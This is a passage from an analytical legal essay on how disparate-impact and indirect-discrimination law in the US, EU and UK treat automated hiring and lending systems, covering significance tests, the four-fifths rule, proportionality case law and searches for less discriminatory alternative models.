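But statistical significance is less objective than the court's argument suggests. In 2003, 6 of 529 tests on Black officers and 3 of 1,260 on white officers were positive, a gap of 2.01 standard deviations in the figures before the court. In 2006, 5 of 522 and 2 of 1,289 were positive, a gap of 1.95. The 2003 gap is just large enough to be significant and the 2006 gap is just too small, even though the ratio between the positive rates was larger in 2006. The simple formula above would give about 2.5 for 2006, so the result for that year depends on the statistical test. It also mattered that the plaintiffs could add the years together. The city objected that the results were not independent because many of the same people took the test every year, but it raised this objection too late for the court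 to consider it properly.

Other courts of appeals have not all taken the same view. The *Jones* court called the case law "sparse and divided" and cited a 1991 Second Circuit decision that found no disparate impact in a gap that was statistically significant but "of limited magnitude". The Third and Ninth Circuits have criticised the four-fifths rule, but a court can reject that rule and still want some proof that a gap matters. Stenger (2015) argued in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston* for keeping a requirement of practical significance.

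Under the First Circuit's approach, the number of applicants matters as much as the ratio of selection rates. Suppose two employers each select 60 of 200 applicants from the first group. One selects 45 of 200 from the second group, for a ratio of 0.75. This fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. The other selects 30 of 200, for a ratio of 0.5 and a gap of 3.6 standard errors. The employer at 0.5 would have to justify its procedure, and the employer at 0.75 probably would not. But if both had 1,000 applicants from each group and the same selection rates, the gap would be 3.8 standard errors at 0.75 and 8.0 at 0.5, and both would have to justify their procedures.

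A larger disparity therefore carries more risk at this step, but only until the gap is clearly significant. Beyond that, a larger gap makes no difference until later in the case. An automated system can reach that point very quickly. If it screens 100,000 people from each group and selects about half, a gap of half a percentage point is significant, with an impact ratio of about 0.99. Anyone who wants a safety margin at this step has to consider the likely number of applicants as well as the ratio.

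### "Considerably more" and "particular disadvantage" in Europe

The EU's Court of Justice has not adopted either American threshold. It came closest to a numerical test in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which concerned a British rule that employees could claim compensation for dismissal only after two years in the job. According to Weerts and colleagues, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. The test was whether a "considerably smaller percentage" of women than men could meet it, and the Court thought that, at first sight, the gap was too small.

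The ratio of these rates is 0.89, so the challenged rule would also have satisfied the four-fifths rule. But chance cannot explain a gap of 8.5 percentage points across a national workforce, so a plaintiff with the same figures would easily have met the First Circuit's test. At this stage, American courts mostly ask whether the gap is due to chance, while the Court of Justice asked whether it was large.

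*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains that a smaller disparity may also require justification if it is persistent and relatively constant over a long period. A rule that disadvantages women slightly for ten years could therefore give a stronger reason to require justification than one that disadvantages them noticeably for a few months.

The EU directives of 2000 do not refer to percentages. Their test is a "particular disadvantage", a phrase that British legislation now uses too. But in *Kalliri*, the later case about the height requirement for police officers, the Court still compared numbers, basing its finding on a disadvantage to "far more women than men".

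Wachter and colleagues collected many such expressions from European cases, ranging from "almost exclusively women" through "considerably more" to "more women". The Court rarely attaches a number to them. When it has, it has found indirect discrimination, or at least enough to require a justification, where women made up 80%, 87%, 87.9% or 89% of the people affected. An Advocate General, who advises the Court on how to decide cases, wrote that 60% would "probably be quite insufficient".

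Each of these figures is women's share of the people a rule puts at a disadvantage, which is very different from an impact ratio. The employer with an impact ratio of 0.5 rejects 140 people from the first group and 170 from the second, so the second group makes up 55% of those it rejects. If it rejected all 200 applicants from the second group, their share would still be only 59%.

The measure works well for a rule that affects a fairly small number of people, most of them women, such as a pension rule for part-time workers, but badly for a competition that most people in both groups lose. In such a competition, a claimant would do better to compare selection rates, much as the Court compared the rates for men and women in *Seymour-Smith*.

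This may help explain the European threshold of 75% that Zehlike and colleagues took from Hacker's article. Wachter and colleagues describe no such fixed threshold in the case law. If 75% means an impact ratio, it fits *Seymour-Smith*, where a ratio of 0.89 did not seem low enough to require justification, but 80% or 85% would fit equally well.

If the figure means a group's share of the people at a disadvantage, it lies between the 60% that the Advocate General thought too low and the 80% that the Court found sufficient. On that reading, it is a fair summary of a few cases about women, although no court has to follow it. It would not be equivalent to the American four-fifths rule, because an employer with a selection-rate ratio of 0.5 would be well below the American threshold but far from reaching the European one.

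### Why Wachter and colleagues think judges have to decide

Wachter and colleagues found no agreed numbers and inconsistent requirements for proof. The Court of Justice has accepted a hypothetical harm in some cases but required a "specific concrete comparison" in others. The relevant statistics depend on whom the rule covers. The Court rejected figures for Berlin because the rule applied throughout Germany, but a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the law covered only Bavarian civil servants. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, has set a lower threshold when the people affected belong to a small minority such as the Roma.

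The seriousness of the harm can matter as well as the number of people who suffer it. Wachter and colleagues think the number of people generally counts for more, so a minor harm to many people can be a particular disadvantage.

Even a lopsided effect may not have to be justified if it leaves existing inequality no worse. In *YS v NK*, an austerity measure cut a type of large pension that went mostly to older men. The Advocate General attributed the apparent effect on men to the fact that they still earned more than women and held more of the senior jobs. Weerts and colleagues conclude that organisations should ask how an imbalance relates to inequality in society rather than aim for a precise threshold.

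Wachter and colleagues therefore conclude that no program can determine whether a system complies with EU law. Before anyone can calculate a disparity, someone has to decide which group to look at, whom to compare it with, how serious the harm is and what evidence to accept. EU law deliberately leaves those decisions to judges. A developer who writes a metric and a threshold into a program makes them for every future case, and so takes over part of the judge's job.

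They recognise that this flexibility lets an organisation that wants to discriminate choose whichever metric makes its system look best. The victims may never find out, because people usually notice discrimination from how another person behaves, and an algorithm gives them no such signals. The paper therefore proposes a standard statistic for courts, *conditional demographic disparity*, which compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of those accepted, among people who are alike in relevant respects. Judges would have the same kind of evidence in every case but would still decide whether the gap was too large.

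The argument is convincing against claims that software can certify a system as lawful. An organisation could still use past judgments to estimate its risk, but the estimate would be rough because there are so few figures.

### The four-fifths rule as a software metric

American law looks easier to automate, because it comes with a number. Watkins and Chen describe how computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a metric that they called "disparate impact". A data set "has disparate impact" by this definition if

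Pr(selected | minority) / Pr(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

Popular software toolkits for testing fairness now include it. Watkins and Chen object that the name of a whole body of law has become the name of one rough check at its edge. The metric leaves out the exceptions in the guidelines and the choice of a comparison group, which mattered so much in *Hazelwood*. It also leaves out the employer's chance to justify the practice. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. (The metric even gets the boundary slightly wrong. A ratio of exactly 0.8 counts as disparate impact under the formula but does not break the rule in the guidelines.)

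The rule also belongs to employment law. According to Watkins and Chen, the federal regulations on fair lending do not mention it in connection with disparate impact. Even the federal office that oversees government contractors, whose predecessor was using the rule by 1974, no longer refers to it in its compliance manual.

The mistake is still easy to find. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that identifies the individual decisions that depended on a person's protected characteristics. The paper calls the four-fifths rule the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States. In one experiment, a model that predicts from census data who earns more than $50,000 stands in for a hiring system. The model's impact ratio for women is 0.078. Correcting the flagged decisions raises it to 0.449, which the abstract describes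 as short of "legal parity".

US law contains no such standard. The paper also applies the 0.80 threshold to a model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, where the guidelines on employee selection do not apply. Barach warns that the tool's output is not a legal determination. The error makes little difference at a ratio of 0.078 with more than 14,000 people in the test data, but it would matter for an employer who found a ratio of 0.85 among 50,000 applicants and concluded they had nothing to justify.

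New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports selection rates and impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. Barach also mentions employers who receive a "failing audit" under this law, but an employer cannot fail by reporting a ratio of 0.7. A plaintiff could cite that figure in a Title VII case, but would also need to know how many people applied, since a ratio of 0.7 could easily be due to chance among 20 applicants but could not be among 20,000.

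## How the size of a disparity affects its justification

Zehlike and colleagues, following Hacker, hold that a practice gets harder to justify as its disparity grows. Their case for a graded law depends most on this principle. European and British judgments contain it, but the judges who apply it have often weighed how badly a practice hurts people, which an impact ratio does not measure. American law has only traces of the principle.

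### Aim, suitability and necessity

The European test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, in which a department store excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The Court of Justice told the German court to ask whether the store's rule met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for meeting that need. If so, according to the passage quoted in the case digest *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, the rule did not breach the principle of equal pay merely because it affected "a far greater number of women than men".

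The size of the disparity does not affect whether there is a real need. A shop that is short-staffed on Saturday afternoons is just as short-staffed whether its rule excludes slightly more women than men or nine times as many.

The size of a disparity also does not affect whether a rule achieves its aim, and a rule that does not is unjustified even if the disparity is small. In the UK Supreme Court's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), Lady Hale gave two examples of rules that fail to achieve their aim. One was a pay scale that was meant to reward experience but was based only on age. The other was meant to make it easier to recruit young people but still applied long after the employees had stopped being young.

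The suitability of an automated selection system depends mainly on how good its predictions are. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2022), in *Discriminatory AI and the Law*, argues that the duty to justify a disadvantage already implies standards for profiling methods, although lawyers and computer scientists still have to work them out. On this view, a carelessly built model could fail the test even with an impact ratio of 0.9.

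The size of a disparity affects the necessity step only indirectly, because a larger disparity leaves more room for a milder alternative. British courts have softened this step. According to *Indirect Discrimination, Justification and Proportionality*, the Court of Appeal avoided the strict necessity test in *Bilka* by balancing a rule's discriminatory effect against the reasonable needs of the business, and the House of Lords later approved this approach. The degree of disparity therefore entered British law partly as a concession to employers, because a rule that was not strictly necessary could now, in principle, survive if its effect was mild enough.

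Taken literally, the passage in *Bilka* means that an employer who satisfies all three conditions wins, however unequal the effect. But the Court wrote only that the number of women was not sufficient by itself, so the number could still count in combination with something else.

### The electricity meters in Dupnitsa

An electricity company mounted its meters six to seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Elsewhere it mounted them at about 1.7 metres. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a shop in the district, could not read her meter and complained of discrimination.

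Ruling on the complaint in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice accepted that the company could legitimately want a secure network and accurate records of consumption. It then gave the Bulgarian court two separate grounds for rejecting the high meters. The first was that a milder measure would achieve the same aims. Even if there was none, the measure would still fail if it "prejudices excessively" the legitimate interest of the people living there, as quoted in *CJEU Case C-83/14 / Judgment*, a page from the EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA).

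Here the Court did reach the last part of the proportionality test, where an organisation can lose even if it has a good aim and no other way to achieve it.

The Court left the decision to the Bulgarian judges, although University College Cork's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* notes that the Court thought the practice appeared disproportionate. Before the national court ruled, the company agreed to move the meters to an acceptable height, according to Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity*.

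The heading of the judgment mentions that the measure was widespread, offensive and stigmatising, and that customers could not monitor their consumption. None of these points involves comparing the proportions of Roma and non-Roma customers who had high meters. Because the company treated everyone in the district alike, the disparity would have shrunk if more non-Roma families had moved in, but the meters would have been just as high and nearly as insulting.

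An impact ratio measures only how unevenly a burden falls. It does not measure how many people bear the burden or how much each of them loses, and the Court seems to have cared about both.

### Enderby and partial justification

A case about pay produced a different link between size and justification, which does not require anyone to weigh harms at all.

Pamela Enderby was a speech therapist in Britain's National Health Service, where almost all speech therapists were women. She earned less than pharmacists and clinical psychologists of similar rank, most of whom were men. Her employer argued in part that it had to offer pharmacists more to attract them. In *Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority* (1993), the Court of Justice accepted that the state of the job market could justify a difference in pay. But if the national court can work out how much of the difference is due to the market, only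 that much is justified. If the exact proportion can't be worked out, the national court has to judge whether market forces were significant enough to justify some or all of the difference, according to a summary from Odbor kompatibility s právem ES, a Czech government department.

Suppose the pay gap is £4,000 a year and a shortage of pharmacists accounts for £2,500 of it. The other £1,500 is unjustified. If the gap had been £2,500, the same shortage would have justified all of it. A larger disparity is harder to justify here because the shortage accounts for only £2,500, however large the gap is.

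*Matching Code and Law* claims that a court must finally call a practice either legal or illegal. *Enderby* also qualifies that claim, because a court can find part of a pay gap lawful and the rest unlawful. Selection cases can't be divided as easily, since an employer either hires a person or doesn't, but one can still ask how much of a gap in selection rates is due to a real difference in ability.

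### Lord Nicholls's sentence

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave the clearest statement of the graded principle in *Barry v Midland Bank Plc* (1999). Lord Nicholls wrote that the more serious the disparate impact on women or men, "the more cogent must be the objective justification". Midland Bank had calculated severance pay from length of service and final salary. Mrs Barry was working part-time when she left, so the bank used her part-time salary and gave her no credit for her earlier full-time work.

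The sentence probably did not decide the case. According to *Barry v Midland Bank*, a note by the trade-union law firm Thompsons, the Lords concluded that the scheme needed no justification, because its purpose was to compensate people for losing a job and Mrs Barry's job was part-time.

Later courts adopted the sentence anyway. The Court of Appeal repeated it in *Hardys and Hansons Plc v Lax* (2005) and added that the tribunal must judge the justification for itself, so an employer cannot succeed merely by showing that its decision was within the range of reasonable ones. The sentence also appears in a four-point summary of the law from a 2008 case against Imperial Chemical Industries, which New Law Journal's *Discrimination* (2008) reports.

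In *British Airways Plc v Grundy*, decided in July 2008, the Court of Appeal was sceptical about weighing the size of a disparity. Mrs Grundy, a part-time cabin crew member, earned about £4,000 a year less than a man doing similar work because her previous contract had carried no annual increments. Women outnumbered men by about 14 to one in the group without increments. Mrs Grundy won, but according to Thompsons' *Grundy v BA (IDS 860)*, the judges thought it far from clear how anyone could gauge the seriousness of a disparate impact. They also held that it did not matter how many employees were affected or how small the pay difference was, since 50p an hour could be the difference between subsistence and poverty.

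In *Grundy*, the Court of Appeal was unwilling to accept a weaker justification from the employer for a less serious impact. This is awkward for anyone who designs a selection system. If a more serious impact needs a stronger justification, a less serious one should be justifiable on weaker grounds, and designers would most like to rely on that part of the principle.

### Mr Homer's law degree

*Homer* is a useful test of what "serious" means because the affected group was very small. Mr Homer was a retired detective inspector who advised police forces on the law. His employer created a new top grade and reserved it for people with law degrees. He met every other requirement, but he was 62 and due to retire at 65, and a part-time degree would have taken at least four years.

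The UK Supreme Court held that the rule put people of the claimant's age at a particular disadvantage. Lady Hale said the modern definition of indirect discrimination was meant to end arguments about how large a disparity must be.

On justification, she quoted an earlier judgment to say that a tribunal has to weigh the employer's need against "the seriousness of the detriment to the disadvantaged group", which the lower tribunals had not done. She pointed out that the employer was not dismissing or demoting Mr Homer but denying him the extra benefits of the highest grade. The most important of these was probably a higher final salary and therefore a better pension. Nobody else seems to have been in his position. She proposed to weigh the loss to each person, not the number of people affected or a ratio.

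She also agreed with the employer's barrister that the employer has to justify the rule itself, not its discriminatory effect. The effect still counts as a harm to weigh against the rule's aim.

In most selection procedures, every rejected applicant loses the same job, and the developer's choice of settings affects only how many people are rejected and which group they come from. If the seriousness of the impact depends partly on how many people are affected, as Lord Nicholls's phrase about the impact "on women, or men" suggests, a better impact ratio makes the procedure easier to justify. If seriousness depends only on what each person loses, the ratio makes no difference to the balance. The British cases do not settle this, but *CHEZ* gives some support to counting the people affected, because the Court of Justice thought it relevant that the measure was widespread.

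### The Uniform Guidelines on weak tests and rankings

Title VII has no balancing step, and both parts of its business-necessity defence concern how the practice relates to the work. The closest thing to a sliding scale is in the Uniform Guidelines, the agency guidance that also contains the four-fifths rule.

Employers often defend a test by reporting the correlation between its scores and job performance, which is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if the scores predict performance perfectly. In a large enough study, even a very low correlation is statistically significant. Under the guidelines' *Technical standards for criterion-related validity studies*, the agencies will closely review an employer's reliance on a test with a low correlation from a large study if the test also has a large adverse impact. The standards set no single minimum correlation for all jobs. But they list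 "the degree of adverse impact" as a factor in deciding whether a test is fit for use, so a correlation that is high enough for one test may be too low for another with a larger adverse impact.

The guidelines also distinguish between ways of using the same scores. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2003), evidence that supports a pass mark may not be enough to support ranking candidates. If ranking has a greater adverse impact than a pass mark, the employer needs evidence that justifies ranking in particular.

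Ranking applicants by score can produce a much larger disparity than using a pass mark. Suppose the scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower. If the pass mark is one standard deviation below the first group's average, 84% of the first group and 69% of the second pass, for an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer instead ranks everybody and has room only for people who score at least one standard deviation above the first group's average, it selects 16% of the first group and 7% of the second, and the ratio falls to 0.42. Automated systems often rank people, so this provision would cover many of them.

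However, the guidelines are not part of the statute, and the proposal to rescind them went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

### Business necessity in Lanning v. SEPTA

American courts have disagreed about how strong an employer's justification must be, but they have mostly disagreed about the requirement's connection with the job. SEPTA, the transit authority for the Philadelphia area, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in twelve minutes. It conceded that this had a disparate impact on women. According to FindLaw's *What Defines Business Necessity in the Discrimination Context*, SEPTA argued roughly that a demanding test was necessary because fitter officers are better at chasing and arresting people.

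The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, rejected this in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). Judge Mansmann held that a discriminatory cut-off on an entry-level exam must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance" of the job. Under SEPTA's approach, an employer could have set the cut-off so high that almost no woman would pass. The risk of an extreme disparity was therefore a reason to choose a strict standard, but the standard is the same for every disparity.

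Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (SEPTA), would have placed a lighter burden on employers where public safety is at stake, as it was with SEPTA's officers, who patrolled alone and on foot. His approach would also use a sliding scale, but one based on the danger of hiring the wrong person rather than the size of the disparity. Sharf (1999), in *Third Circuit's Lanning v. SEPTA Decision*, reported that neither the U.S. Supreme Court nor any other circuit had yet interpreted the wording Congress adopted in 1991.

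SEPTA won the second appeal, which FindLaw's *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002) summarises. It still conceded the disparate impact, but it won because it had proved that the run measured the minimum that a transit officer needs for the job.

Douglas El challenged SEPTA's policy of rejecting applicants with certain criminal convictions, arguing that it excluded more minority applicants than white ones. Judge Ambro wrote that the court had reservations about such a policy in the abstract, but SEPTA won because El had presented no evidence to rebut its expert testimony.

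All of these standards are stricter than the one the Justice Department now favours. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that, under the department's standard, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

### Whether an accurate model always has a defence

Barocas and Selbst expected employers to defend data mining as a business necessity because it predicts performance. They argue that Title VII "would appear to bless" the system unless a plaintiff has a practical way to show that the patterns data mining finds are spurious.

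This argument does not depend on the size of the disparity. If two models are equally accurate, the same defence applies to one with a ratio of 0.3 as to one with a ratio of 0.7.

*Lanning* is an obstacle to this defence, at least in the Third Circuit. An employer that ranks applicants by predicted performance and takes the top 10% is relying on an argument much like SEPTA's, that more is better. Even an accurate prediction that people above the line will probably do better than people below it does not show that those below cannot do the job. The guidelines' rule on ranking supports the same conclusion. But *Lanning* concerned a cut-off on an entry-level exam, and a court could decline to extend it to an employer with 50 vacancies and 5,000 competent applicants, since that employer has to choose among them somehow.

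### Two tests with the same correlation

Suppose two employers use different tests for different jobs, so neither could use the other's test. Each has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Both tests have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, so the scores account for 9% of the variation in performance.

| | Milder test | Harsher test |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from the first group | 300 | 300 |
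| Selected from the second group | 234 | 120 |
| Impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Gap in standard errors | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | 0.20 | 0.65 |

(The last row assumes bell curves with the same spread in both groups.)

In the EU or the UK, a court might not require any justification for a ratio of 0.78. If it did, it would find that both employers want competent staff, that their tests are equally suitable for finding them, and that neither has a less discriminatory alternative. It would then weigh each employer's need for its test against the test's effect on the second group, which gets 66 fewer places than the first under the milder test and 180 fewer under the harsher one. On Lord Nicholls's principle, the employer at 0.40 needs a stronger justification than the employer at 0.78, but both have the same justification.

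The employer at 0.40 may still win. Both employers win if a correlation of 0.3 is strong enough to justify the larger gap, and both lose if it is too weak to justify even the smaller one. The size of the disparity decides the outcome only if the correlation is strong enough to justify the smaller gap but not the larger one.

In the United States, both gaps are statistically significant, so both employers have to show business necessity. Their evidence is equally strong, and the statute gives a court no reason at this step to treat them differently. In the Third Circuit, each would have to prove that its pass mark represents the minimum the job requires, and a good impact ratio would not help prove this. The guidelines might treat the two differently. Both tests fail the four-fifths rule, but the one with the 0.40 ratio is more likely to get a close review if the agencies regard 0.3 as a low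 correlation.

The equal correlations conceal a difference, however, which an expert witness could bring out in either system. Suppose that in both jobs the first group really does perform better on average, by half a standard deviation. If nothing else about a test separates the groups, then

gap in scores = correlation × gap in performance = 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations

A gap of that size would give the second group a selection rate of 25% and an impact ratio of 0.83. The real gap on the milder test is 0.20, so performance accounts for three-quarters of it. On the harsher test the gap is 0.65, and performance accounts for less than a quarter. The rest comes from something else that the test picks up, such as the kind of school people went to. (If supervisors' ratings are an unreliable record of performance, the true correlation is higher than 0.3, and performance explains more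 of both gaps.)

This applies the reasoning of *Enderby* to selection and connects the size of a disparity with its source, which Hacker considered more important for justification. If the correlation stays the same, a larger gap is harder to attribute to a real difference between the groups. That is probably the best reason for the guidelines to treat weak tests with a large adverse impact as suspect, and unlike Lord Nicholls's principle, it does not depend on how much a judge thinks a lost place is worth. But none of these judgments applied this argument to a selection test, and an employer with a harsh test would have little reason to raise it.

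### A direction without a number

An obvious objection to the graded principle is that nobody can predict the result of the weighing. Lord Nicholls said there seemed to be "no particular criteria" for weighing a justification, and the judges in *Grundy* could not see how to measure the other side of the balance either. After the UK Supreme Court sent *Homer* back to the employment tribunal, agediscrimination.info's *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* told employers that the tribunal's decision was difficult to predict.

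Brightmine reports that the tribunal found the employer's rule unjustified. The tribunal had reached the same conclusion in 2008, and the appeal tribunal had agreed on that point, so the answer was more stable than the commentary suggested. But another employer could not have learned from the decision how much Mr Homer's lost pension counted, or whether a smaller loss would have changed the result.

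A developer can still compare systems without knowing how much the size of a disparity affects its justification. If two versions of a system predict performance equally well and have impact ratios of 0.40 and 0.78, the second, which has the smaller disparity, is at least as easy to justify on any of the accounts above.

Knowing that a larger disparity needs a stronger justification is less help when reducing the disparity also reduces accuracy. Suppose one version has a correlation of 0.35 and a ratio of 0.60, while another has a correlation of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.78. The first has the stronger justification, but it also has a larger disparity to justify. To choose between them on legal grounds, the developer would need to know how much loss of correlation a court would accept for a given reduction in disparity, and no judgment specifies this. A developer can face this choice when setting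 Zehlike and colleagues' θ, because moving accurate scores towards a common distribution makes them less accurate. After *Lax*, a British employer cannot count on a tribunal to defer to a reasonable choice, because the tribunal will do its own weighing.

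## Less discriminatory alternatives and the size of the remedy

American courts weigh accuracy against disparity at the last step of a Title VII case, when the plaintiff proposes an alternative to a procedure the employer has justified. The outcome depends on how much the alternative would reduce the disparity and how much accuracy the employer would lose. If the plaintiff wins, the size of the disparity also largely determines how much back pay the employer owes.

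### What "equally effective" means

Title VII does not define an alternative. In 1991, Congress required plaintiffs to prove one under the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that the law was unclear on that date. Justice O'Connor had written in 1988 that an alternative's costs help to show whether it would be "equally as effective" as the employer's practice, but only three other justices joined that part of her opinion. A majority adopted her view in *Wards Cove*, and Congress then undid that decision.

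Lower courts have disagreed ever since. Some require an alternative to be equally effective, and others accept one that is "comparably" effective or of "substantially equal validity". The Uniform Guidelines use similarly loose wording. In housing cases, the federal housing department rejected the stricter test in 2013, tried to adopt it in 2020 and rejected it again in 2023. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* concludes that Congress probably meant the looser test, since it had repudiated *Wards Cove*.

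Under the looser test, a plaintiff can propose an alternative that is slightly less accurate if it greatly reduces the disparity. In 2021 the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac gave the example of a lending model with a factor that barely improves its predictions but substantially lowers acceptance rates for Black borrowers. In the regulator's view, keeping the factor would be a violation, because the same model without it is a less discriminatory alternative.

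Courts also expect employers to bear some costs, though not unlimited ones. In a 1971 decision, the EEOC wrote that the reasonable level of expense "would increase in direct proportion to the extent of the impact". This is the most explicit graded principle in the American material, and it resembles Lord Nicholls's sentence in *Barry*. But it comes from a single agency decision, which courts do not have to follow.

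Nobody has settled how much a less discriminatory alternative must reduce the disparity. The plaintiff needs evidence, not just speculation, that the alternative would reduce it. Commentators have complained since at least 1977 that the law sets no minimum reduction.

### Four models for the same job

Suppose an employer has 480 vacancies and 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. It chooses among them with model A, and a plaintiff's expert produces three alternative models. Accuracy is the share of applicants whose job performance the model predicts correctly.

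| Model | Accuracy | Selected from each group | Impact ratio | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in use) | 80.0% | 300 and 180 | 0.60 | – | – |
| B | 80.0% | 292 and 188 | 0.64 | Yes, if 8 places are enough | Yes, if 8 places are enough |
| C | 79.4% | 267 and 213 | 0.80 | No | Probably |
| D | 74.0% | 246 and 234 | 0.95 | No | Probably not |

On the strict reading, only B can count as an alternative, and it would give the second group just eight more places. A court that also required a substantial reduction in the disparity would find no alternative. On the lenient reading, the employer would probably have to accept C, which makes six more mistakes per 1,000 applicants and gives the second group 33 more places.

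D is much less accurate, so most courts would presumably reject it. The EEOC's 1971 principle might help the plaintiff a little, since the employer would have to accept more expense if A's ratio were 0.3 instead of 0.6. But the EEOC was discussing money, and a court might not treat lost accuracy the same way.

An alternative can also serve the policy's goal better while reducing the disparity, especially if it replaces human judgment. Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, studied about 1.5 million stops by Californian police in 2022. They estimated each person's chance of carrying contraband and simulated searching everyone above a certain risk. Some versions of this policy found more contraband than the officers did, with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. They present this as an illustration of a method, and a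 court would need to examine the policing practices more closely.

### Why equally accurate models can differ

The table assumes that B exists. Many different models can predict the same outcome about equally well, and research on this fact, called *model multiplicity*, suggests that something like B usually exists.

Two models can be equally accurate but have different impact ratios because they make mistakes about different people. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 in each group could do the job. One model wrongly selects 15 men and 5 women, and wrongly rejects 5 capable men and 15 capable women. It selects 60 men and 40 women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. Another model wrongly selects 10 people from each group and wrongly rejects 10 from each, so it selects 50 men and 50 women, for an impact ratio of 1. Both models select 100 people and make 40 mistakes about 200 applicants,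 for an accuracy of 80%.

Developers produce such variety without trying, because they choose which data and features to use and how to fill in missing values, and because most training methods involve some randomness. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, a shorter version of their law review article, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) treat models as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than a threshold, ε, that suits the context. They argue that a less discriminatory model almost always exists within that range, because a developer who looks only at accuracy is very unlikely to find the least discriminatory one by chance.

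How much a disparity can be reduced depends on how many mistakes the model makes, because the reduction comes from redistributing them. A very accurate model leaves little room for reduction, even if its disparity is large. Black and colleagues think that models in employment, credit and housing often make enough mistakes to leave a good deal of room.

This weakens one of Selbst's objections. He doubted that anyone could trace a disparity to its cause, but a plaintiff with a better model does not need to know why the old one was worse.

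### Searching every linear model

Retraining a model repeatedly may turn up a better one, but failure proves little. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that can also show that no alternative exists, at least within a limited class of models. It covers linear models, which add up weighted features and approve everyone above a cut-off, and it solves this problem:

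minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀)

Here f₀ is the lender's model, f is a possible replacement and Δ is the disparity. FNR is the share of good borrowers whom a model rejects, and FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Limiting both error rates protects the lender better than limiting total mistakes, because an approved defaulter usually costs more than a rejected good borrower.

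They tested the method on three public data sets: home-equity credit applications from the scoring company FICO, German credit records, and census data used to predict income. On each, they trained two kinds of model under three sets of conditions, such as a lender tightening its standards, for a total of 18 audits. They minimised the gap between the groups' false negative rates, though the method can also use approval rates.

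They found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and in 14 of them the software proved that no linear model could do better within the limits. In one of the FICO audits, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. (The groups there were people with long and short credit histories, which are not protected groups but often serve as a proxy in audits.)

These figures come from the data used for the search. On separate test data, the gap still shrank in 15 of the 18 audits, which Gillis and colleagues regard as a good result. But the limits that protect the lender held much less often. In 16 audits, the new model was worse than the old one on at least one of the two error rates. Some of these differences were tiny, but in one German audit, where the test set had only about 200 people, the share of defaulters approved rose from 34.4% to 62.3%. A lender could reasonably deny that such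 a model was equally effective.

Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024), in *Modernizing Fair Lending*, object that fair-lending law concentrates on gaps in approval and interest rates and overlooks differences in how accurately a model predicts creditworthiness for each group. A search for a less discriminatory model that minimises only the gaps in approval or interest rates could therefore leave a more serious disparity in accuracy in place.

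### Proof with hindsight

A plaintiff has an advantage over the developer because the plaintiff already knows who applied. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows how easily someone could abuse this. A rule could memorise the developer's old data, select exactly the people in it who turned out well, and also select every later applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless for choosing anybody in the future.

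No court would accept this rule, but ordinary flexible models can also memorise data, and no sharp line separates them from the absurd case. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance. It must be reasonable to project that the algorithm will be at least as accurate as the original on new people and that its disparity will be "significantly lower". This definition allows no expected loss of accuracy and requires more than a token reduction in disparity, so B in the table above would probably fail.

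They also consider the excuse that any reduction in disparity must cost accuracy. If the groups differ in the share of people who will do well, a perfect model cannot have equal selection rates. But the conflict begins only above a certain level of performance. They measure usefulness as

U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of capable people selected, FPR is the share of other people selected, and λ is the relative weight of mistaken selections. An equally useful model with no disparity exists, in principle, whenever the employer's model scores no more than

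U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of capable and other applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of capable people in each group.

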